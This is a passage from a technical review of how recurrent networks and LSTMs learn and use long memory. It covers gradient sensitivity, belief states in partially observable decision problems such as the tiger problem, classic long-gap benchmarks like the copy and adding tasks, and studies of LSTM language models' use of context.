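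The LSTM's counter was imprecise because its gates did not saturate fully. If a cell adds 0.99 for every a and subtracts 0.98 for every b, it is off by 1 after 100 of each. Even with perfect gates, counting has a limit, since a 32-bit floating-point cell that counts in ones stops at 16,777,216. Still, the two designs differ greatly in their ability to count, and the difference comes from the gates. An LSTM also loses this ability when its input gate is tied to its forget gate. The time-warping argument derives exactly this tied form, so it explains how an LSTM sets its time scale but not how it counts.

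### Why long memory is hard to learn even with healthy gradients

Zucchet and Orvieto showed that a long memory is difficult to learn even when the error neither vanishes nor explodes, and they call this difficulty the curse of memory. As a recurrent network remembers for longer, more past applications of its weights affect its present state, and a small change to those weights alters that state more.

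They worked this out for a single linear unit, $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$, with $\lambda < 1$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{dh_{t+1}}{d\lambda} = \lambda \frac{dh_t}{d\lambda} + h_t$$

so the sensitivity accumulates the state, which itself accumulates the inputs. For independent inputs with variance 1, the averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t^2] = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

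The sensitivity grows much faster than the state as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The table gives the square roots of these averages. Its last column covers the case where $\lambda$ is the output of a sigmoid and training adjusts the sigmoid's input instead of $\lambda$ itself, which multiplies the sensitivity by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in steps | Typical size of state | Sensitivity to $\lambda$ | Sensitivity to the sigmoid's input |
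|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 501 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 22 | 15,800 | 16 |

When the memory is ten times as long, the state is about thirty times as sensitive to $\lambda$. The loss is then steep near the right value of $\lambda$ and flat over a wide range further away, so a step size that suits one region is wrong for the other. The sensitivity is even greater when successive inputs are similar.

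The last column shows why LSTMs are less affected. The forget gate acts as $\lambda$, and its sigmoid removes most of the growth. Scaling the inputs down as $\lambda$ rises removes the rest. With a factor of $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, held fixed while differentiating, the last column becomes 0.64, 0.70 and 0.71. An input gate that starts nearly closed has a similar effect, which is another reason to use chrono initialization, besides time scales.

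Keeping the units separate also helps. Zucchet and Orvieto trained two kinds of linear network to copy another linear network with a long memory. In the first, every unit fed into every other. In the second, each unit fed only into itself, its inputs were scaled, and its decay rate was set through an exponential function. The second did much better with a tenth of the weights. Most of the gain came from separating the units, as they found by adding the features one at a time. Separation lines up the directions in which the loss is most sensitive with individual weights, so an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can compensate. An LSTM's cells are separate along the direct path and mix only through the gates.

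In their tests on text at the start of training, GRUs with chrono initialization kept gradients of constant size across time scales, and preliminary runs with LSTMs showed the same trend. The theory assumes linear units that don't interact and does not address how much a network can store.

Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought in the amount of data. Even a gradient of reasonable size is useless if noise drowns it. He asked for the largest distance, or lag, at which the contribution of a past step to the gradient can still be told apart from noise, given $N$ training sequences. The strength of that contribution at lag $\ell$, call it $s(\ell)$, is to a first approximation the product of the gates between the two steps, plus corrections for the indirect routes and for the optimiser. The number of sequences needed to detect it is proportional to

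$$s(\ell)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how often the noise produces extreme values. Ordinary Gaussian noise has $\alpha = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$. Noise with heavier tails, which training by gradient descent often shows, has a smaller $\alpha$ and a larger $\kappa$.

If $s(\ell)$ falls exponentially, as $\lambda^\ell$, the reachable lag grows only with the logarithm of the data:

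$$\ell_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\kappa \log(1/\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and Gaussian noise, ten times as much data extends the reach by about 11 steps. With $\lambda = 0.99$, it adds about 115. Noise with $\alpha = 1.5$ cuts these gains by a third. If $s(\ell)$ falls as a power law instead, the reach grows much faster, as a power of $N$. Cells with widely different time scales slow the decay of $s(\ell)$, so changing the architecture or the starting biases can extend the reach more than collecting data. Because gates are bounded, Livi expects the decay to become roughly exponential at long enough lags in any real network. His scaling laws also assume that the indirect routes are smaller than the direct one, which is questionable in the earlier example with $W_f = 8$.

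The data also affect what a network learns to keep. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) develops an exact theory for linear networks in which storing the past helps less as the inputs become more predictable. This result is hard to apply to the T-maze, where the corridor is perfectly predictable and only the sign is worth storing. The theory concerns average statistics over a sequence, which a rare cue barely affects.

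The learning rate matters too. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) draws on more than 35,000 trained networks and finds that they bridge a delay in one of two ways. Their activity either passes through a region where it changes very slowly or follows a repeating loop. Which mechanism emerged depended on the details of the task, and the emergence of both followed scaling laws that relate the learning rate to the length of the delay.

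Making part of the training data easy can work around the missing signal. In *The RNN Homunculus* (2026), networks had to combine two bits from a sequence of 100 steps. The informative bits appeared near the end in 40% of the training sequences, so the error signal had not yet faded when it reached the gates. The test sequences were all hard. Performance was best when the easy bits fell within a window of intermediate length, such as the last 10 steps. A much shorter window left too few uninformative steps for the network to learn to hold its state, and with a much longer one the easy sequences were no longer easy.

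## Theory: how much of the past a good decision needs

A cell whose forget gate stays close to 1 can hold a value for thousands of steps, but this doesn't determine which values are worth holding. If the agent knows the probabilities that govern its world, what it needs to remember can be specified exactly, and is much smaller than the full interaction history.

### The belief state

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is always in one of several states, which the agent cannot see. Each action moves the world to a new state with probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that depend only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The new state then produces an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. The belief state $b$ gives the probability of each state in light of everything the agent has done and seen. After each step, Bayes' rule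 turns the old belief state into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate the update with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and walls at both ends keep it on the row. The agent starts on one of the three plain squares with equal probability. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent made the same observation both times, so it learned where it was likely to be by combining that observation with its actions.

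The formula for updating the belief state uses only the old belief state, the last action and the last observation. The expected reward of an action also depends on the history only through the belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore have the same best action, and an agent that updates its belief state can discard the history without lowering its expected reward. This result goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

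To compute the belief state, an agent has to know $T$ and $O$, which in reinforcement learning it usually does not. The belief state can also be very large, because it contains one number for each state of the world. In Battleship, every possible layout of the ships is a state.

### One cell as a running sum of evidence

When a problem has only two hidden states, the probability of one of them is enough to summarize the past. In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door.

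Let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and let $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds. Each time the agent hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$, and each time it hears the tiger on the right, it divides them by the same number. In logarithms this becomes a sum:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} \pm 1.73$$

The order of the readings does not matter, and a left reading cancels a right one, so the whole history reduces to the number of left readings minus the number of right readings.

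| Lead | Log-odds | Probability that the leading side is correct | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for the repeated game, which is to listen until one side leads by two readings. This takes 2.7 readings on average. When they reduced the reliability of listening to 65%, each reading was worth only 0.62 in log-odds, and the best policy was to wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 readings. A less reliable sensor therefore requires more memory, even though the world still has only two states.

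An LSTM can keep this sum in one cell. Code a reading as +1 or −1 and give it a weight of 1.32 in the candidate, which makes the candidate ±0.87, half of 1.73. While the agent listens, the forget, input and output gates are all 1, so the cell state is $L/2$ and the hidden state is

$$h_t = \tanh(L_t/2) = 2p_t - 1$$

This is the belief, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agent opens a door, the forget and input gates have to drop to 0, so the network needs the previous action as an input.

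The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. A trained LSTM could earn the same reward by storing the lead in some other form, or by storing only whether the lead has reached two. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a network encodes probabilities, and testing for that requires examining its recurrent state.

### When forgetting is correct

Now suppose that the tiger changes sides with probability $H = 0.01$ at every step, without the agent noticing. Between two readings, $p$ becomes $(1-H)p + H(1-p)$, which is the same as

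$$2p - 1 \;\to\; (1-2H)(2p-1)$$

The agent's lean towards one side is multiplied by 0.98 at each step. When the odds are near even, the log-odds shrink by the same factor, so old evidence loses half its weight in about 34 steps. An agent that never discounted old evidence would do badly. After 500 steps with the tiger on one side, its log-odds would be around 600, and after a switch it would need roughly another 500 readings before it favoured the other side.

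A constant factor of 0.98 still revises the belief too slowly when the agent is confident. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the optimal rule in terms of log-odds and found that human subjects follow it imperfectly. Before each new reading, the rule limits the log-odds to $\ln\frac{1-H}{H}$, which is 4.6 for $H = 0.01$, because the agent can never be more than 99% sure that no switch has just happened. With the 85% sensor, the optimal log-odds level off at about 6.1 after a long run of agreeing readings, and three contrary readings in a row reverse the belief. A running sum with a constant factor of 0.98 would climb to 87 and need 35 contrary readings.

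Glaze and colleagues found that a sum with a constant leak comes close to the optimal rule when each reading is weak evidence, and that a sum with a fixed ceiling comes closer when each reading is strong. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) likewise finds that the log-odds can saturate when changes are rare. An LSTM can imitate a ceiling because its candidate value takes the previous hidden state as an input. If that input has a negative weight, a reading that agrees with the cell's content adds little, while a contrary reading counts almost in full.

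The best amount of forgetting depends on $H$, the probability that the correct side switches between readings. If $H = 0$, the agent should add up all the evidence. If $H = 0.5$, the present side is independent of the previous one, and only the latest reading matters.

### Linear memories that track the belief state

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of sum to any finite number of states. They studied linear recurrent memories, in which the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a nonlinear function of the input. Let $w_k$ be the vector of logarithms of the beliefs at step $k$, before rescaling. The exact update is

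$$w_k = \log\!\big(T \exp(w_{k-1})\big) + \log(E^\top y_k)$$

where $T$ is now the matrix of transition probabilities, $E$ is the matrix of observation probabilities, and the vector $y_k$ marks which observation occurred. The last term adds the new evidence. The first term is normally nonlinear, because several old states can lead to the same new one and their probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm.

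If every state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, each sum has only one term and the logarithm cancels the exponential. The update becomes

$$w_k = P\,w_{k-1} + \log(E^\top y_k)$$

where $P$ only reorders the entries. This linear memory reproduces the log-belief exactly, with one number per state. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for deterministic worlds in which states merge, where the input has to include a few recent observations and the time step.

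For worlds that follow a deterministic rule except for random deviations with a probability of order $\varepsilon$, they multiply the old state by $1-\delta$ and the new evidence by $\delta$. With a suitable $\delta$ proportional to $1/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the long-run probability of naming the wrong state is at most of order

$$\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

The Bayes-optimal method has the same rate. The formula makes sense because deviations occur at a rate of about $\varepsilon$, and after each one the memory needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to gather enough evidence for the new state.

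This requires a surprisingly short memory. Zhao and colleagues simulated a two-state world with a 90% sensor and used $\delta = 0.7/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this multiplies the old state by 0.85 at each step, giving a half-life of about four steps, even though the world deviates only once in 100 steps. When the sensor is this good, a few recent readings are enough to identify the current state, and older ones mainly delay the response to a change.

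Memory helps little in a highly random world. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the same example gives $H = 0.5$ again, where no sequence model can do better than a rule that uses only the latest observation.

Zhao and colleagues constructed these memories from known probabilities, so the theorems do not describe what training finds. In their experiment, agents moved around a ring of 12 positions with noisy beacons. Agents with a hand-built memory learned good policies quickly, while those with a trained linear memory called S5 did worse, even with 256 units instead of 12. The form of the memory also mattered. Agents that received the exact log-beliefs learned slowly and erratically because the values kept drifting further below zero, but the same values converted to probabilities gave the best results.

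The theorems apply only partly to an LSTM. If $P$ leaves every entry in place, an LSTM with constant gates can compute the update, with the evidence rescaled to fit the candidate's range. If $P$ moves values between entries, the forget gate cannot move them, because it only scales each cell's own content. The values would have to pass through the hidden state and the candidate, which both squash them.

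### How few bits are enough

Good decisions often need less than the full belief state, as the tiger problem shows. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) asked in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* how much reward an agent must lose if its memory has only $B$ bits. The unavoidable loss depends on how often beliefs that call for different actions come up, how much reward a wrong action loses, and how much uncertainty about the right action remains after the agent has used its memory and the current observation. Confusing beliefs that call for the same action loses no reward at that step.

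In one of their examples the bound is exact. An object moves at random around a circle of $K$ positions, and the agent earns 1 at each step if it names the current position. With probability $q$ the sensor shows the position, and otherwise it shows only how far the object has just moved. The smallest possible loss is

$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right)$$

where $\gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, and $K$ is a multiple of $2^B$. With 64 positions, six bits lose nothing. Five bits lose half of the reward on every step without a position reading, and four bits lose three quarters. An agent with five bits can reach this limit by tracking the position's remainder after division by 32 and guessing between the two positions that fit.

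In principle, a single 32-bit LSTM cell has more than enough bits for this circle. The bound gives the minimum size for any memory, but it doesn't show that an LSTM can come close to that minimum. It doesn't establish whether the network can read, update and protect 64 distinct values in one cell.

### Worst cases

These examples have few states and simple rules, but in general, finding the best policy is hard even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. They also showed that, most likely, no efficient procedure can carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training is a form of advance computation, so this result also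 applies to LSTMs of reasonable size.

The hard part is finding the best action from the belief state, since updating the belief state is easy when one can list the states. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review later proofs that even approximately optimal planning is hard. They also point out that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions the agent receives no information about the hidden state. Real sensors usually reveal something, and theorists have since looked for conditions under which that is enough to make planning tractable.

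### When a short window is enough

Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, assume that the last $m$ observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state. The falling pole satisfies this with $m = 2$ if its position and speed make up the whole state. The best policy then needs only a window of length $m$. In some of these problems, though, the number of samples needed for learning must grow in proportion to $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions, $A^m$ is 16 for $m = 2$ and about a million for $m = 10$.

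Golowich and colleagues allow noisy observations. Their condition, observability, requires that when two beliefs differ by some amount, the resulting forecasts of the next observation differ by at least $\gamma$ times that amount, where $\gamma$ is not the discount factor. The 85% sensor has $\gamma = 0.7$. If one agent believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, they expect to hear it there with probabilities 0.78 and 0.5. Under this condition, an agent that starts with the wrong belief and updates it by Bayes' rule approaches the correct belief exponentially fast on average, however the hidden state changes. Old observations therefore have little effect, and a window whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size gives nearly optimal decisions.

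The resulting planning algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues show that no algorithm can do substantially better if the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles, is true.

The T-maze violates the condition completely, with $\gamma = 0$, because the observation in the corridor is the same whether the goal is north or south. It meets the condition of Efroni and colleagues only if $m$ is as long as the corridor. The two theorems therefore explain why agents often manage with a few stacked frames, but they don't cover tasks that reward remembering something from much earlier.

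### Summaries that outlast a window

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a weaker condition that does cover some of these tasks. A problem is $\rho$-decodable if one can guess the hidden state from a single observation and be right with probability at least $\rho$, whichever state it is. If a T-maze shows the agent its position in the corridor, each observation fits only two states, goal north and goal south, and a coin toss picks the right one half the time. This maze is therefore ½-decodable at any length.

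Their planner makes such a guess at every step. Over roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one guess is right with probability $1-\delta$. Given which guess was right, the planner could discard everything before it and compute the belief state from the later actions and observations. Without that information, it keeps and updates a probability for each recent guess. These probabilities can carry information from far outside the window. The belief state may depend on the entire history and still have a compact summary, which is more like a recurrent state than a stack of frames. But the planner is given the model, and the theorem does not cover a network that has to learn its summary by gradient descent.

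Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a summary that needs no model. A memory trace is a running average of the observations,

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, y_t$$

with one entry for each possible observation. It works like an LSTM cell with a constant forget gate $\lambda$ and a constant input gate $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is a fraction, as opposed to an irrational number, the trace determines any finite history exactly. In practice this is of little use, because two histories that agree on the last $m$ observations have traces at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda^m$ apart, and telling them apart takes an extremely steep function.

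Eberhard and colleagues measured the difficulty of learning by the size of the set of functions that the learner has to search. For $\lambda < \frac{1}{2}$, learning is about equally hard with traces and windows. For larger $\lambda$, it can be far easier with traces. In a T-maze with a corridor of length $k$ and four possible observations, the difficulty grows as $4^k$ for windows and at most as $k^3$ for traces. Learning is easier with traces here because most conceivable histories never occur in the maze, and a large $\lambda$ keeps the few that matter distinct.

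They also trained agents on the maze with a standard reinforcement learning method. In long corridors, agents with traces succeeded more often than agents with a window as long as the corridor. The window agents' networks had become too large to train well.

The best $\lambda$ for the maze is $(k-1)/k$, which Eberhard and colleagues set from the known length of the corridor. For 70 steps it is 0.986, and the sign contributes only about 0.005 to the trace at the junction, which the policy has to detect. An LSTM can do better in principle by closing its input gate after the sign, but it has to learn both the input and forget gates from reward, starting from a default forget gate value of 0.73.

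## Experiments on artificial sequences and text

Supervised learning makes it easier to test whether training finds suitable gate settings than learning from rewards does, because each training sequence comes with its correct answer and the network's outputs do not affect what it sees next. If the network fails, the cause lies in its design or its training.

### How the 1997 tests excluded shortcuts

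Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that many earlier tests of long memory included short training sequences, from which a network could learn a rule and then extend it to longer ones. In nearly all of their own tests, every training sequence therefore had a long gap between the relevant input and the answer.

Other tests were so easy that random weight guessing solved them. In one, a network reads 500 to 600 values, each 1 or −1, and reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd. An earlier method needed about 3,400 trials on a version with 250 to 500 values and still made errors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew all the weights of a small recurrent network at random until it classified 100 training sequences correctly. This took 250 draws on average, and the networks then classified the test sequences almost perfectly. For their main tests they chose tasks that need many weights or very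 precise ones, which makes guessing infeasible.

### Bridging 1,000 steps

The simplest long-gap task, which the paper labels 2a, has only two sequences. Both run through the same 99 symbols in the same order, but one begins and ends with x and the other with y. The network predicts the next symbol at every step, and only the last prediction requires memory.

| Method | Gap in steps | Successful runs | Training sequences until success |
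|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 22–78% | 254,000–1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | none within 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | none within 5 million |
| Neural sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

Real-time recurrent learning computes the gradient forwards while the sequence runs. If the weights change only at the end of a sequence, the gradient is the same as in full backpropagation through time, so the error vanishes in the same way. For this reason, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected backpropagation through time to fail at a gap of 10, though they ran it only at 100. The chunker is a pair of networks that compresses predictable stretches of a sequence. When they replaced the 99 fixed symbols with random ones, the chunker failed, while the LSTM succeeded in every run after 5,680 sequences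 on average.

Their hardest task of this kind, 2c, also makes the time of the answer unpredictable. Each sequence begins with a start symbol, then x or y, then a long run of random distractor symbols. Once the run has reached its minimum length, a trigger symbol appears with probability 0.1 at each step. The network must then name the x or y from the beginning.

| Minimum number of distractors | Different distractor symbols | Average occurrences of each | Training sequences until success |
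|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 135,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 203,000 |

The network needed only 1.6 times as much training to bridge a gap twenty times as long, provided that the number of different symbols grew with the gap. Training took much longer when the same symbols appeared more often. Each symbol has its own weights into the gates and the cell, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attribute the slowdown to oscillations in the weights of frequent symbols. The observations in a corridor are an extreme case of such repetition.

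The network had two cells and needed to store one bit. Its cells had no forget gate, so they retained their content perfectly from the start of training, and the task tested whether the network could learn to store the right symbol and ignore the rest. The 1,000-step result does not carry over to an LSTM with a forget gate and the usual bias of 1, whose cells initially lose half their content in about two steps.

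### Sums, products and order

A cell that stores a cue with two possible values can drift a little and still have the right sign. The adding task instead tests whether a cell can hold a real number. At each step the network receives a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. The markers identify two numbers, both in roughly the first half of the sequence, and at the end the network must output their sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.04, which is 0.16 in the original sum.

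An LSTM with 93 weights learned this after 74,000 sequences of length 100, 209,000 of length 500 and 853,000 of length 1,000. On 2,560 test sequences it made at most one error on average at each length. At length 1,000, individual runs needed between 370,000 and 2,020,000 training sequences.

The adding task suits an LSTM cell because the cell adds by construction, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also trained the network to output the product of the marked numbers. With sequences of length 100, the network needed 482,000 training sequences to reach a loose standard of accuracy and 1,273,000 to reach a stricter one.

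In another task, two symbols, each X or Y, appeared among distractors, and the network had to report both in order. It learned the four possible orders after 31,390 sequences. With three symbols and eight orders, it took 571,100. The typical solution used a single block of cells. The block stored the first symbol, and its content then affected how it changed when the second arrived. The network could do this because the cells' outputs fed back into their own gates and inputs.

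Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected their training method to struggle with a delayed exclusive-or, in which the network must determine whether two distant inputs differ. Remembering only one input doesn't help, because the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no. In the adding task, remembering one number removes half of the variance in the answer, so the network can learn to store one number first and the other later. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought that the full gradient, which their method cuts off at the edge of each cell, might solve the exclusive-or but would need more computation.

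### Streams with no marked ends

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset their networks after every sequence. This mattered on the embedded Reber grammar, one of their benchmarks, in which a fixed diagram generates strings whose second symbol is T or P. After a random stretch, the same letter appears again just before the end. The LSTM solved this task in all but 2 of 150 runs, after as few as 8,440 strings. The fastest rival method needed 25,000 strings and succeeded in only some of its runs.

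If the strings are joined into one stream without resets, a cell that adds 1 for every T and subtracts 1 for every P holds a running total. After a few strings, a content of 3 could mean that the latest symbol was a T or a P. After 100 strings the total has a typical size of 10, where the squashing function is so flat that a final T and a final P lead to outputs only about 0.0002 apart. The network could cancel the old value at the end of each string by adding its exact opposite, but any small errors would accumulate in the cell. A forget gate that closes at the end of each string removes the content whatever its value.

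Gers and colleagues added the forget gate to handle continual input streams. On their benchmarks, only the LSTM with forget gates succeeded, while the 1997 LSTM and the other recurrent networks failed. However, the network with forget gates had to learn to retain its content, which the 1997 cell had done automatically.

### The copy task

In the copy task, the network reads ten symbols, each drawn at random from an alphabet of eight, then a long run of blanks, and then a signal to reproduce the ten symbols in order. It must store 30 bits, compared with one bit in task 2c. It must also keep the order, so it has to route successive symbols to different places in its state.

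A network without memory does best by outputting blanks until the signal and then guessing. Its average loss per step is

$$\frac{10 \ln 8}{T+20}$$

where $T$ is the delay. This is 0.040 for a delay of 500 and 0.010 for 2,000. The loss is small because only ten outputs depend on the past, so a curve that stays flat near zero can mean that the network has stored nothing.

Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a 40-cell LSTM on this task, and it never improved on the memoryless loss. In the same study, LSTMs did well on the adding task with sequences of up to 750 steps. The adding task required less storage, and this version was also easier to begin learning. One marked number was in the first half of the sequence and the other was anywhere in the second half, sometimes just before the end. The network could therefore learn to remember one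 of the two numbers from examples with short gaps, which the 1997 version did not offer.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared the LSTM with a unitary recurrent network, whose recurrent weights preserve the length of the state vector so that the error doesn't shrink as it passes back through the time steps. In *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) then lengthened the copy task to 1,000 and 2,000 steps. An LSTM with 68 cells stayed at the loss of a model with no memory. A more flexible unitary network with about the same number of weights reached zero loss, after about 2,000 training iterations on the 1,000-step task.

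The starting biases account for much of the LSTMs' failure to hold 30 bits for long in these experiments. *Eigenvalue Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks for Short Term Memory* (2019) reports that even an LSTM with 192 cells and about 158,000 weights failed to beat the baseline. Its initial forget-gate bias was −2, which sets the gate near 0.12 and leaves less than a billionth of a stored value after ten steps. We can therefore learn little from its failure about how much 192 cells can hold.

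Tallec and Ollivier tested their bias rule on the copy task with 128 cells. For a delay of 500 steps, the rule draws each cell's time scale uniformly up to 750 steps. A cell in the middle of that range keeps about a quarter of its content over the delay, while a cell with the default bias of 1 keeps about $10^{-68}$. At delays of both 500 and 2,000, LSTMs with the rule got below the loss achievable without memory and did far better than those with the default bias. When the delay varied from sequence to sequence, the two did equally well with a maximum delay of 500, but LSTMs with the rule did clearly better with a maximum of 1,000. They also learned the 750-step adding task seven times faster.

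The rule's benefit mostly disappeared when recent inputs mattered most. The LSTM needed 1.37 bits per character with the rule and 1.38 without it to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. When it read images of digits one pixel at a time, in a scrambled order that spreads related pixels far apart, it classified 96.3% correctly with the rule and 95.4% without it.

Tallec and Ollivier also tested the theory of time warping directly. The network had to output the previous character of a random sequence in which each character was repeated a variable number of times. Simple recurrent networks failed at moderate repetition. Networks with a constant leak succeeded only when every character was repeated the same number of times, while gated networks also succeeded when the number varied. After training on up to 50 repetitions, however, accuracy fell from 100% to about 75% at ten times that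 number. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* addresses the related problem of adjusting an already trained network when the data arrive at a different time resolution.

In *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (2016), an LSTM variant that stores redundant copies learned the copy task much faster than a standard LSTM, though slightly more slowly than a unitary network. When the length of the task varied, the unitary network learned slowly, while the variant was hardly affected. The redundancy itself did not help, because the standard task requires the network to store only a few symbols.

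### Capacity per weight and per unit

In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) tried to separate what recurrent networks can store from what they learn to store. They trained each design with hundreds to thousands of different settings, such as learning rates and starting biases, and kept the best result. The study used thousands of years of processor time.

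They measured two capacities. The first is how much a network can store in its weights about its task. They drew $b$ random inputs, gave each a random label of 0 or 1, and trained the network to reproduce the labels. If it gets a fraction $p$ of them right, it has stored

$$b\,\big[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits, which is $b$ when every label is right and zero at chance level. All the designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, and about 5 on average. The LSTM stored slightly less per weight than a simple recurrent network.

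The second capacity is how much of the input the state can hold. Collins and colleagues gave each network a vector of 64 random numbers to reproduce some steps later. Every design reproduced the vector almost perfectly with at least 64 hidden units per layer and lost part of it with fewer, so each unit held about one real number.

By these measures, the LSTM uses its weights inefficiently for storage. With 64 inputs and 128 cells it has 98,816 weights, enough for a simple recurrent network with 283 units and therefore more than twice the input memory. Yet Collins and colleagues found that all the designs predicted text about equally well when given the same number of weights. If input memory had limited their performance, the simple network should have predicted text best.

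The designs differed much more in how easily they learned. On a task that required counting several independent streams of parentheses, and on sums written out as text, one-layer simple recurrent networks succeeded only after a far larger search for good settings. With random settings on the parentheses task, training diverged in 21.5% of runs for one-layer simple networks and 12.0% for LSTMs. The GRU was the easiest to train at that depth. Most practitioners try only a few settings, so reliable training matters more to them than a small loss of capacity.

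The input test used a single vector and did not require the network to ignore other inputs during the delay, so the figure of one real number per unit applies to storage under mild conditions. A network that must protect 64 numbers from hundreds of later observations could store much less per unit.

### How far back a language model reads

LSTMs were the standard language models before transformers, and text let researchers test their memory on data that was not designed for the purpose. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained three-layer LSTMs on newspaper articles and Wikipedia, then altered the preceding text at test time and measured the rise in perplexity on the next word.

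When an LSTM language model was given only the latest 150 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of newspaper text, its perplexity rose by only about 1%. For Wikipedia text, the same rise occurred at 250 tokens. Predicting rare words required more than 200 tokens of context, frequent words about 50, and words such as "the" only 10. Changing the size of the network, or the number of steps over which training sent the error back, changed the overall perplexity but had little effect on these distances. The standard setting sent the error back about 70 tokens, so the network used words from further back than the error had travelled in training.

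Word order mattered over a much shorter range. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token window had a negligible effect unless the window covered the latest 20 tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random ones raised the loss, so the LSTM apparently kept a rough record of which words had occurred, close to a topic, but lost their order. The networks had never seen shuffled text in training, which should if anything exaggerate the harm from shuffling and makes the absence of harm more convincing.

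Khandelwal and colleagues then examined words that had appeared earlier in the text. The table gives the rise in perplexity on newspaper text, relative to a context of 300 tokens.

| Change to the context | Words that also occur in the latest 50 tokens | Words that occur only further back |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything beyond 50 tokens | 3.5% | 12% |
| Remove only the earlier occurrences of the word itself | 9% | 2% |

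When a word had appeared nearby, the LSTM relied on that specific occurrence, which suggests that it copied the word. The general meaning of the passage mattered more than the word itself when the earlier occurrence was distant.

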